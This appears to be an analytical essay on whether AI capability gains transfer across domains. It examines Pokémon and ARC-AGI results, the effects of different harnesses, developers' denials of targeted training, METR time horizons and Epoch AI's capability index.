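qingze also tried to reproduce Anthropic's *FireRed* result with a harness of about 800 lines. Fable 5 saw one screenshot per turn, along with its own notes, and could only press buttons or rewrite the notes. The game was a Chinese translation. The model won its first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of 65.40 dollars, and qingze stopped the run after 2,000.

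This supports the start of Anthropic's claim but leaves most of the game untested. The 2,000 turns advanced the game's clock by about 19 minutes, and qingze estimates that a human playthrough takes 25 hours. At that rate, finishing would take roughly 158,000 turns and cost $5,800. qingze's estimate of tens of thousands of turns is too low given these figures. The real number could be quite different because some parts of the game are much harder than others.

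The model's reasoning showed that it already knew the game. On turn 78, it expected its rival to choose the creature Charmander and then start a fight, neither of which had happened yet. It also wrote down a delivery errand, including the city and the person to visit, 141 turns before it received the parcel. qingze had instructed it not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon.

Even if Anthropic never trained Claude to play Pokémon, Claude's pretraining data almost certainly included a great deal about the game, which accounts for much of its knowledge. This can't explain why newer models play so much better, though, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was presumably trained on similar material. The later models may have become better at reading the screen, keeping notes and using what they knew.

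Some of that improvement may come from closely related training. The notice on the stream rules out training on Pokémon games, but not on other video games or on tasks in which the model operates a computer by looking at screenshots. Going from office software to a game is fairly near transfer if the model uses screenshots and buttons for both.

### What a denial is worth

Leech was at first suspicious of the Pokémon example. His "perhaps overcynical" assumption was that developers optimise for any benchmark people talk about a lot. He asked why Anthropic wouldn't also train on the game, since it had already built an elaborate harness. But he said an explicit denial would change his mind. Someone then pointed to the notice on the stream, which seems to have satisfied him.

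A denial should change one's mind more if the developer would have been unlikely to make it after training on the task. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that Anthropic trained Claude on Pokémon. If the company would post the notice 90 per cent of the time when it hadn't, and 10 per cent of the time when it had, seeing the notice lowers the chance to 10 per cent:

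0.5 × 0.1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1

For the security skills, the calculation again starts at 50 per cent, here the chance that the programming data included a substantial number of security tasks. Anthropic could truthfully say that it had not "explicitly" trained the attacking skills whether or not the data included such tasks. If it would say so 90 per cent of the time without them and 60 per cent of the time with them, the chance falls only to 40 per cent. The second denial is therefore much weaker evidence about the training data than the first, even if Anthropic is completely honest.

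I think the Pokémon notice is good evidence for the models it covers, because it names a specific kind of training and posting a false notice would risk embarrassment for the sake of a game. It is less clear that the notice covers Fable 5. Leech's discussion took place when Claude Opus 4.5 was current, and the statements qingze quotes from the Fable 5 launch are about the harness, not the training.

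It also matters whether the people who deny training an ability know what was in the training data. Hershey worked on Anthropic's go-to-market team, which handles sales, and Carlini and colleagues published through the team that tests models for dangerous abilities. They could have asked the colleagues who chose the training tasks, but they didn't explain in either statement how anyone checked. If nobody has counted, the developers may not know how many exercises in a large programming collection involve security.

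The most useful disclosure would be a count of the relevant training tasks. Anthropic could publish the number of tasks that involve finding, repairing or exploiting vulnerabilities, and their share of all reinforcement learning, without releasing the tasks. For Pokémon, it could report whether the training included any video games and how much of it involved acting on screenshots. Scores from before and after each round of training would show when each ability appeared.

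Researchers could test Anthropic's explanation directly by training two copies of a smaller model on the same programming tasks, but leaving out everything related to security for one of them. If that copy became nearly as good at exploits as the other, the explanation would look right. A third copy, trained mainly on security, would show how much direct training helps, which is needed to calculate a spillover ratio.

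Anthropic may not want to publish details that would help competitors or attackers, but it could show them to outside reviewers. It has already given outside reviewers additional detail on a different claim about Mythos Preview, that human researchers and not earlier AI models were responsible for the advances behind it. Anthropic acknowledged that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public.

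## The ARC puzzles, designed to resist preparation

Outsiders can rarely find out what a commercial model was trained on, so Anthropic's denials are hard to assess. A test on which preparation didn't help would avoid this problem. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet tried to build such a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI-1). The ARC Prize Foundation, which he later co-founded, has added two harder versions and tests commercial models on all three.

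### A different rule in every task

An ARC task consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In this invented example, each number stands for a colour and 0 is an empty cell:

```
Example 1      Example 2      Test

0 2 0          5 0 0          3 0 0
0 0 0          0 0 1          0 0 6
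4 0 0          0 0 0          8 0 0

  ↓              ↓              ↓

0 0 0          0 0 0
0 0 0          0 0 0            ?
4 2 0          5 0 1
```

In both examples, the coloured cells end up in the bottom row. In the test grid, the 3 and the 8 are in the same column and can't both go there. Someone who thinks of the cells as falling objects will put the 3 on top of the 8, although neither example shows stacking. Real tasks use up to ten colours and grids of up to 30 by 30 cells.

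Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to measure how efficiently a system learns a new skill, because enough practice can make a program superhuman at Go without making it good at learning anything else. ARC Prize's paper introducing the third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that each task therefore has its own rule and too few examples for statistical learning. The tasks require no language or facts, only basic notions such as objects and symmetry. For official scores, ARC Prize uses tasks it has never published.

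ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the grids but combined several rules or steps in a single task. People spend about 30 seconds on a task in the first version and about 300 seconds in the second.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes it as the first major change of format since 2019. On each turn the player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a key, undo the last move or click a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to experiment to discover both.

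ARC Prize published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 hidden. It uses 55 of the hidden games, the semi-private set, to test commercial models. These games pass through the model developers' servers, which carries a small risk of a leak. The hidden games are harder than the public ones, and most of their mechanics do not appear in the public set. The designers also checked that no two games were too similar. Two games failed this check if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

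ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and kept only games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games is based on this test and doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100 per cent. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games.

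The score depends on how many actions a player needs to finish each level:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

The human baseline is roughly the median number of actions among testers who finished the level, and the rules limit the credit for beating it. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last and total 15. Suppose a model finishes only the first three levels and takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on each. Each of those levels scores 25 per cent, so the whole game scores 25 × (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15, or 10 per cent.

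Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time between them. The score therefore measures how much experience of a game the model needs, not how much computation it uses.

### The scores since 2025

OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. By February 2026 the top score was 84.6 per cent, and in September GPT-6 reached 95.0 per cent.

ARC-AGI-3 scores rose even faster. At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. (ARC Prize had first put Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in front with 0.37 per cent, using the second-best tester as the human baseline.) The table shows some of the later results in per cent, from ARC Prize's *Results*, with all dates in 2026:

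| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.78 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.16 |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 96.5 | 83.9 | 72.44 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 98.5 | 91.3 | 97.46 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.55 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.72 |
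| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.00 |

The jump from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 is partly due to a change of harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, and 99.9 per cent with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses the developer's own features for managing a long conversation. GPT-6's entry in the table evidently comes from the second harness, and the other scores close to 100 probably do too, although ARC Prize doesn't list the harness beside them.

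The early scores aren't perfectly comparable either. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, Opus 4.8 scored 1.5 per cent with a new prompt that explicitly invited models to pass information to their next turn. Retesting the six earlier models with this prompt would have cost about 40,000 dollars, so ARC Prize left their scores as they were.

### Why scores fell with each new version

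Models that did well on one version of ARC have twice scored close to zero on the next. o3 achieved a breakthrough on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, but months later it scored 3.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Both versions use the same grid format, so the format can't explain the drop. But the newer tasks are also harder for people, who spend ten times as long on them. o3's failure may therefore show only that it couldn't yet keep track of several rules at once.

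Gemini 3.1 Pro's results are more extreme. It scored 98 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, while its preview version scored 0.37 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The two tests differ in format, scoring and the skills they require.

The scoring explains only a little of this. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. A model that finished every level at that slowest permitted pace would score (1 ÷ 5)², or 4 per cent. A model that finished only the first level of each five-level game, but at the human pace, would score 6.7 per cent. Gemini scored 0.40 per cent under the revised rules, so it must have finished very few levels, if any, beyond the introductory ones.

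The format mattered more. OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work the game out again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI then ran the public games with a setup that kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

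Losing this much memory would handicap anyone, but most of Gemini's failure must have another cause. Even if the same settings had tripled Gemini's score in March, it would still have been only a little over 1 per cent.

Models could apparently read the grids and use the controls. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that let a model run Python code to search its record of the game. On a variant of one game, the harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent. On another game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 per cent with or without it. Neither game is among the three for which ARC Prize says the researchers built the harness, so the results fit uneven transfer to new games better than no transfer at all. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* instead presents them as a contrast between a familiar game and an unfamiliar one, and ARC Prize likewise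 concludes that such harnesses don't help in unseen games.

Familiarity with older games could even hinder a model. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize found cases where a model mistook a new game for one it knew from training.

In the spring of 2026, models' skill at inferring rules from finished examples transferred poorly to games in which they had to produce their own examples by experimenting. Some later models show the same gap. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, while Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9 and 72.44 per cent. A different harness may account for part of that contrast, but a high score on ARC-AGI-2 doesn't guarantee one on ARC-AGI-3.

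### Training for the puzzles

Chollet's design works only if practising some ARC tasks helps little with others. ARC Prize now doubts that this holds for the first two versions, because developers can generate practice tasks. A developer can have a model invent new tasks and solve them, check the solutions with a program, train the model on the reasoning behind the correct ones, and repeat. With millions of tasks, most hidden rules will resemble one that the model has practised. A model trained on cells that rise, slide sideways or pile up would have little left to discover in the falling-cells example above. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) already listed two public tools for generating such tasks.

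ARC Prize believes this kind of training has affected frontier models' scores, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its evidence is the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor any colours, but the reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC tasks assign to those numbers. Gemini 3's training data evidently included a good deal of ARC material. That doesn't prove deliberate preparation, since people have discussed ARC tasks online for years and the model could have learned the colours in pretraining.

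Entrants in ARC Prize's competitions prepare openly, and their results show how much preparation can help. NVIDIA's team won the 2025 contest with 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Its model had only 4 billion parameters, was trained on synthetic puzzles, and continued training during the test. The general model o3 had scored 3.0 per cent that spring. The two scores come from different hidden tests, but such a large gap strongly suggests that preparation helps.

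A purpose-built system can also raise a general model's score. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that Poetiq's system, in which Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly revised its candidate programs, scored 54 per cent at 30 dollars a task. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6 per cent at 2.20 dollars a task without such a system.

The evidence that Anthropic deliberately prepared Opus 5 for ARC-AGI-3 is circumstantial. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public. Anthropic could have built similar games and rewarded the model for exploring them well, much as developers already pay for practice tasks in programming. The games would suit reinforcement learning because a program can check whether the player has won.

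The best evidence comes from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Anthropic could hardly have prepared for it specifically, so a general gain in reasoning should have appeared there too. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, but the results can't show what Anthropic trained on.

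ARC Prize explained Opus 5's result differently, crediting stronger logical reasoning. The model translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections, which ARC Prize hadn't seen a model do before. Astra went further and invented a shorthand in which, for example, "retract10 to2" described a change to one of the game's mechanisms. These methods could well come from training in mathematics and programming, which would make the ARC scores a striking example of transfer. But a model that had practised on thousands of similar games might have developed the same shorthand.

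The usual reply to the suspicion that models were prepared for the test is that the hidden games have new rules, so a model can't learn which moves win them by practising the format on public games. This is a convincing argument against memorisation in particular.

The reply is weaker against practice on a broad range of similar tasks, especially for the first two versions, whose hidden tasks resemble the public ones. ARC-AGI-3's hidden games were meant to fix this by using different mechanics from the public games. Even so, practice could teach a model a routine that works in nearly any game, such as trying every control once, noting what changed, and looking for a state that ends the level. A model that learned this routine from synthetic games and used it to discover new rules would have transferred a skill, but only to a similar kind of game. Its score would be good evidence that it can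 learn new puzzle games, but much weaker evidence that it can learn an unfamiliar job.

Performance in other new games would help to separate these possibilities. OpenAI reports a demonstration by Ethan Mollick in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model scored only 7.8 per cent on the official ARC-AGI-3 test, so this suggests some ability beyond ARC. But the game is a sequel, and the model had presumably read a lot about the original.

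At least three companies had models above 97 per cent within eleven weeks of Astra's result. This rapid rise could reflect either general progress or targeted training, as could Anthropic's and OpenAI's similar hacking results, and the more generous harness probably helped. Anthropic's small model Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82 per cent in October, a month before Fable 5.2 scored 97.72 per cent. If Anthropic trained both models on the same collection of practice games, practice alone was not enough for a high score.

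### One model, two harnesses

The two harnesses gave Astra very different scores, as Pokémon harnesses did for other models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before replying:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
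| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes in its visible reply. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. Neither harness contains any strategy for the games.

With the Standard harness, Astra did worse at low reasoning effort than at none. ARC Prize doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that without private reasoning, the model does its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness carries forward. At low effort, some of that thinking may move into the private part, which the harness discards. At higher settings, Astra may think well enough each turn to make up for the loss.

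In the bottom row, the Provider Adapter raised the score from 35.2 to 96.7 per cent even though there was no private reasoning to preserve. The improvement at that setting presumably came from better access to what had already happened in the game.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* takes a harder line, emphasising that the adapter with no reasoning beat the Standard harness with maximum reasoning by 34 points. It also corrects a widespread comparison, which TNW itself had published, between Astra's 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8. Those scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra 62.7.

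But the harness can't be what gives a model the ability to work out a game, because it holds no information about the games. In OpenAI's July test, GPT-5.6 Sol had retained reasoning and compaction but scored only 38.3 per cent on the easier public games. In September, Astra had similar support and solved nearly everything in the harder hidden set. The ability to infer the rules therefore seems to be in the model, while the harness determines whether the model can build on what it inferred ten moves earlier.

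Chollet made a similar distinction after OpenAI's July test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepted general settings that every customer can use. (That headline's comparison is uneven, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 per cent on the public games and Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on the hidden ones.) By his standard, Astra's 99.9 per cent is legitimate, and the Duke harness is closer to what he wanted to exclude.

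OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so the Standard harness puts Astra in a situation unlike its training. A person who had to rely on written notes would probably learn to write better ones after a few games. Astra could choose what to record and still lost more than a third of its score with the Standard harness, so its skill at learning games depends partly on working under familiar conditions. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with this harness too.

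Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, said in OpenAI's announcement that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. His statement rests on the Provider Adapter run at maximum effort, in which Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. That run cost 17,332 dollars for 55 games, or about 315 dollars a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly 13 dollars for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

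ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they won. Instead, models that understood a game's mechanics generally played about as efficiently as people. The organisation regards Astra as meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim it is a general intelligence, because every ARC-AGI-3 game has fixed rules and a definite way to win.

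## Comparing progress across many domains at once

Even a perfect ARC score covers only one family of puzzles. If training on mathematics and programming made models better at most things, scores should rise together in many domains, including some that resemble neither subject. METR and Epoch AI have both collected scores across domains, which METR converts into human working time and Epoch AI combines into an index. Both find that scores mostly rise together, but this could also happen without transfer.

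### METR's comparison of time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024.

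Those tasks all involved software or research. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared them with nine existing benchmarks and with data on Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving. METR ran almost no new tests. It took published scores, estimated how long each benchmark's tasks would take a person, and fitted a curve:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h ÷ t)

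Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50 per cent. With β at 0.6, roughly the average for METR's own tasks, a model succeeds on about 35 per cent of tasks twice as long as its horizon and 14 per cent of tasks eight times as long. For multiple-choice tests, METR added a term to account for lucky guesses.

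Many benchmarks publish only one overall score per model, which isn't enough to work out both h and β, so METR assumed β was 0.6 and found the horizon h that would produce the published score. On METR's own suite, this shortcut's estimates were usually within 25 per cent of the full method's and never off by a factor of two.

The human times are rougher:

| Data | Tasks | Source of the human times |
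|---|---|---|
| METR's suite | software and research | timed attempts, with estimates for about 24 of 170 tasks |
| SWE-bench Verified | software repair | annotators' estimates |
| LiveCodeBench | contest programming | 8, 20 or 40 minutes by difficulty, from one METR researcher's own practice |
| MATH | contest mathematics | the same researcher's times on 28 problems |
| Mock AIME | harder contest mathematics | his estimate of how to divide a three-hour exam |
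| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | two experts' estimates |
| OSWorld | operating a computer from screenshots | length of demonstrations |
| WebArena | using websites | published records of people doing the tasks |
| Video-MME | questions about videos | length of the video |
| RLBench | moving a simulated robot arm | length of demonstrations |
| Full Self-Driving | driving | distance between driver interventions, at assumed speeds |

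METR lengthened some of these times to allow for human failures. People complete 72.36 per cent of OSWorld tasks, so a two-minute demonstration counts as 120 ÷ 0.7236, or about 166 seconds.

The results fall into a few groups:

| Domain | Horizon of the best models, early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science questions and programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
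| Computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's driving system | not comparable with the others | about 20 months |
| Video questions | no meaningful horizon | none |

Within the first group, the horizon on METR's own suite was about 100 minutes and doubled about every 4 months. The horizon on Mock AIME doubled fastest, about every 3 months. METR saw no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

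The size of the computer-use gap is uncertain. METR puts it at 40 to 100 times in its summary, about 50 in its results section and about 100 in its conclusion. If the software horizon was 100 minutes, the computer-use horizon was between 1 and 2.5 minutes. Inaccurate clicking may explain part of the gap. OSWorld reports inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75 per cent of the failures sampled. But models also did badly on WebArena, where they can read a page's structure as text, so clicking can't be the whole problem.

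The measure doesn't work for questions about videos, because a longer video doesn't necessarily make a question harder when the answer may depend on a few seconds of it. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7 per cent of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4 per cent about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, although no video in the test is that long.

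### What a hundredfold gap amounts to

A hundredfold gap is about 6.6 doublings. At one doubling every 4 months, computer use would take about 27 months to reach the level that software has today, and at one every 7 months, just over 46. A fortyfold gap would take 21 to 37 months at the same rates. METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind fits a fiftyfold gap and the 4-month doubling time.

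The growth rate matters more than the size of the gap. At the pace of Tesla's system, a hundredfold improvement would take 11 years. If two domains grow at the same rate, the one behind never catches up, because the leader's horizon also grows a hundredfold in that time.

Equal multiples of the horizon may not be equally hard to achieve, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. They estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

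This could make the computer-use gap easier to close than it looks. A fiftyfold gap between 2 and 100 minutes covers 5.6 doublings, about 70 per cent of which lie in the flat region. However, Nguyen and Fithian studied only software tasks, and the relationship could have a different shape for computer use.

### Later evidence on the gaps

METR still expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to "range over several orders of magnitude", according to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) gave the extreme example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about 2 minutes.

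Choosing a different domain can also make AI look far more advanced. Epoch AI cites a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu in which chess programs of the early 1990s already had time horizons of hours or days. The calculation depends on a speculative link between chess ratings and thinking time. Even if that link holds, the result doesn't imply that those programs could do a day's office work.

A newer benchmark suggests that task length misses much of what makes computer use hard for AI agents. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) groups tasks by how long a skilled person would need. Agents found 76.3 per cent of the longest group hard, 57.4 per cent of the middle group and 44.4 per cent of the shortest. Longer tasks were harder, but agents also struggled with nearly half of the tasks that people finish quickly. The paper attributes this to the demands of reading a screen and interacting with it, and concludes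 that trends from software carry over only partially.

Performance also varies widely across tasks within AI research. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that its coding agents, working on their own, completed 79 per cent of internal research tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those that involved launching them, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Task length made less difference. In October, the agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks.

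Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons are much shorter on real research than on benchmarks, and grow more slowly. OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, whereas METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR times people who are new to a task. They take longer than a company's own staff would, which makes METR's horizons longer. Even so, skill on benchmark tasks seems to carry over only partly to real work in the same field.

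### How few long tasks there are

shash42 objected to the software trend itself. In *How to game the METR plot*, he pointed out that the best models of 2025 had horizons of 1 to 4 hours, but METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60 per cent of the tasks lasting 1 to 2 hours and none of those lasting 2 to 4 hours. There were only six tasks in the longer group, mostly from computer security contests, and their failure pulled the model's estimated horizon down to 59 minutes.

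He suspected that Anthropic had avoided security training because of its dangers. If so, the low score reflected the topics of six tasks more than their length. Many of the other tasks involved training machine-learning models, which developers also have strong reasons to teach their AI systems to do. The time horizon could therefore grow because training covered more of the tested topics, even if no developer was trying to improve its METR result.

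shash42 also suspected that the fitted curve guaranteed an exponential trend. A METR employee, who was speaking personally, replied that a quite different curve gave the same trend, and another reader got a similar result without assuming any particular curve. This persuaded shash42 that the curve mattered less than he had thought. But changing the curve does nothing about the choice of topics, which he still considered the bigger risk.

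METR has since enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, but models have improved faster than METR could add long ones. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that human times are more often guessed for the longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian find that 29 per cent of all tasks use expert estimates instead of measured times. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and changed older models' horizons less. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

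These uncertainties matter more for comparisons between domains than for the long-run trend, which covers horizons from seconds to hours. If each of two horizons could be half or double its estimate, a fiftyfold gap between them could be anywhere from about 12-fold to 200-fold. The gap would still be large, but a two- or threefold difference between mathematics and programming could easily be error.

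### A single factor behind many scores

Epoch AI studied the same question by comparing how models rank on different benchmarks. Suppose five models rank A, B, C, D, E in mathematics and C, A, B, D, E in law. Their rank correlation is 0.7, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Across the pairs of benchmarks Epoch AI examined, the median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. How models rank at programming is therefore a good predictor of how they rank in other domains.

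When many tests are correlated like this, a single number can summarise most of the differences between models. For example, four hypothetical models might score 20, 40, 60 and 80 in mathematics and 30, 40, 70 and 80 in law. On a graph, these four points lie close to a sloping line. Principal component analysis finds that line, and each model's position along it is its score on the first component, which here accounts for about 99 per cent of the variation. The second component measures how far each model lies to one side of the line, which shows whether it is better at mathematics or at law than its overall level suggests.

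With real benchmarks, the first component explains much less of the variance, about half in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The weights Epoch AI published for twelve leading benchmarks were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, so a model that scores high on this component tends to do well on all of them. Epoch AI filled in missing scores using the five most similar cases, which may make the pattern look tidier than it is.

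Other researchers have found different numbers of factors. The *ADELE technical blog*, which describes a method for evaluating AI, cites two studies from 2023. Ilic found one general factor, while Burnell and colleagues found three, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The number can depend on which tests and models a researcher includes.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

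Epoch AI's index works somewhat differently from principal component analysis, because it has to compare models that took different tests. Each model gets one capability number, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. The expected score is then

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 should score about 12 per cent, one at 150 should score 50 per cent, and one at 160 about 73 per cent. Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may share no benchmarks, but a chain of other models and benchmarks connects them.

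Only differences between scores on the scale have meaning. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It rates only models with at least four benchmark results. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) objects that the modelling assumptions determine the size of these intervals, much as they do for IQ.

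Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and security. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model rated 160 overall. Because Epoch AI rescales all these indices to the same level as the general one, they can show that a particular model is unusually strong at mathematics, as GPT-6 Astra was, but not that AI in general has progressed further in mathematics than in programming.

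### What remains once the general factor is removed

If a single ability determined every score, only noise would remain after the first component. Epoch AI found a second component just large enough to distinguish from those in random data. Benchmarks in which a model uses tools to work through a task had positive weights, including The Agent Company (0.42), OSWorld (0.35) and the factory-building game Factorio (0.33). The negative weights were on visual tests such as Video-MME (−0.35) and on FrontierMath Tier 4 (−0.26).

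The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models, from Sonnet 3.5 to Opus 4. The five lowest were all OpenAI models, including both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. The component therefore seems to reflect differences between developers rather than ability.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on apparently unrelated tasks, so raising it improves the model on all of them. This would imply strong transfer. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work to improve each one, so broad gains reflect coverage of many domains rather than transfer between them.

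Epoch AI sees the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. If their coding skill had carried over fully, they should have been. But Claude's weakness in mathematics and vision could also have come from its pretraining data, its image processing or how long it thought before answering. The weakness in mathematics was temporary, since Claude Fable 5 later solved nearly 90 per cent of FrontierMath Tier 4.

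### Why moving together doesn't show transfer

A developer that never got any transfer could still produce strongly correlated scores. Here are three hypothetical generations of one model:

| Year | Mathematics | Programming | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 30 | 25 | 40 |
| 2025 | 50 | 45 | 55 |
| 2026 | 75 | 70 | 72 |

The rank correlation between any two subjects is 1. The developer might have trained only on mathematics, with the skill carrying over to programming and law. It might have bought more training material for all three subjects each year, or made the model larger each time and pretrained it on more text about everything. All three explanations produce the same table, so no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish them.

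Epoch AI acknowledges that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark, simply because the newer ones used more computation. METR's results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, which tends to raise their correlation with other long-running tests. Comparing only models of similar age and size would remove part of this effect, but not the part due to spending, since a richer developer can afford better training in every domain at once.

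METR's driving data show progress without direct transfer from language models' training on mathematics and code. Tesla's driving system is not one of the language models in the comparison, so that training can't have improved it directly. Its time horizon still grew exponentially, though more slowly than theirs. Better chips, more data and steady investment may be enough to produce improvement in each domain.

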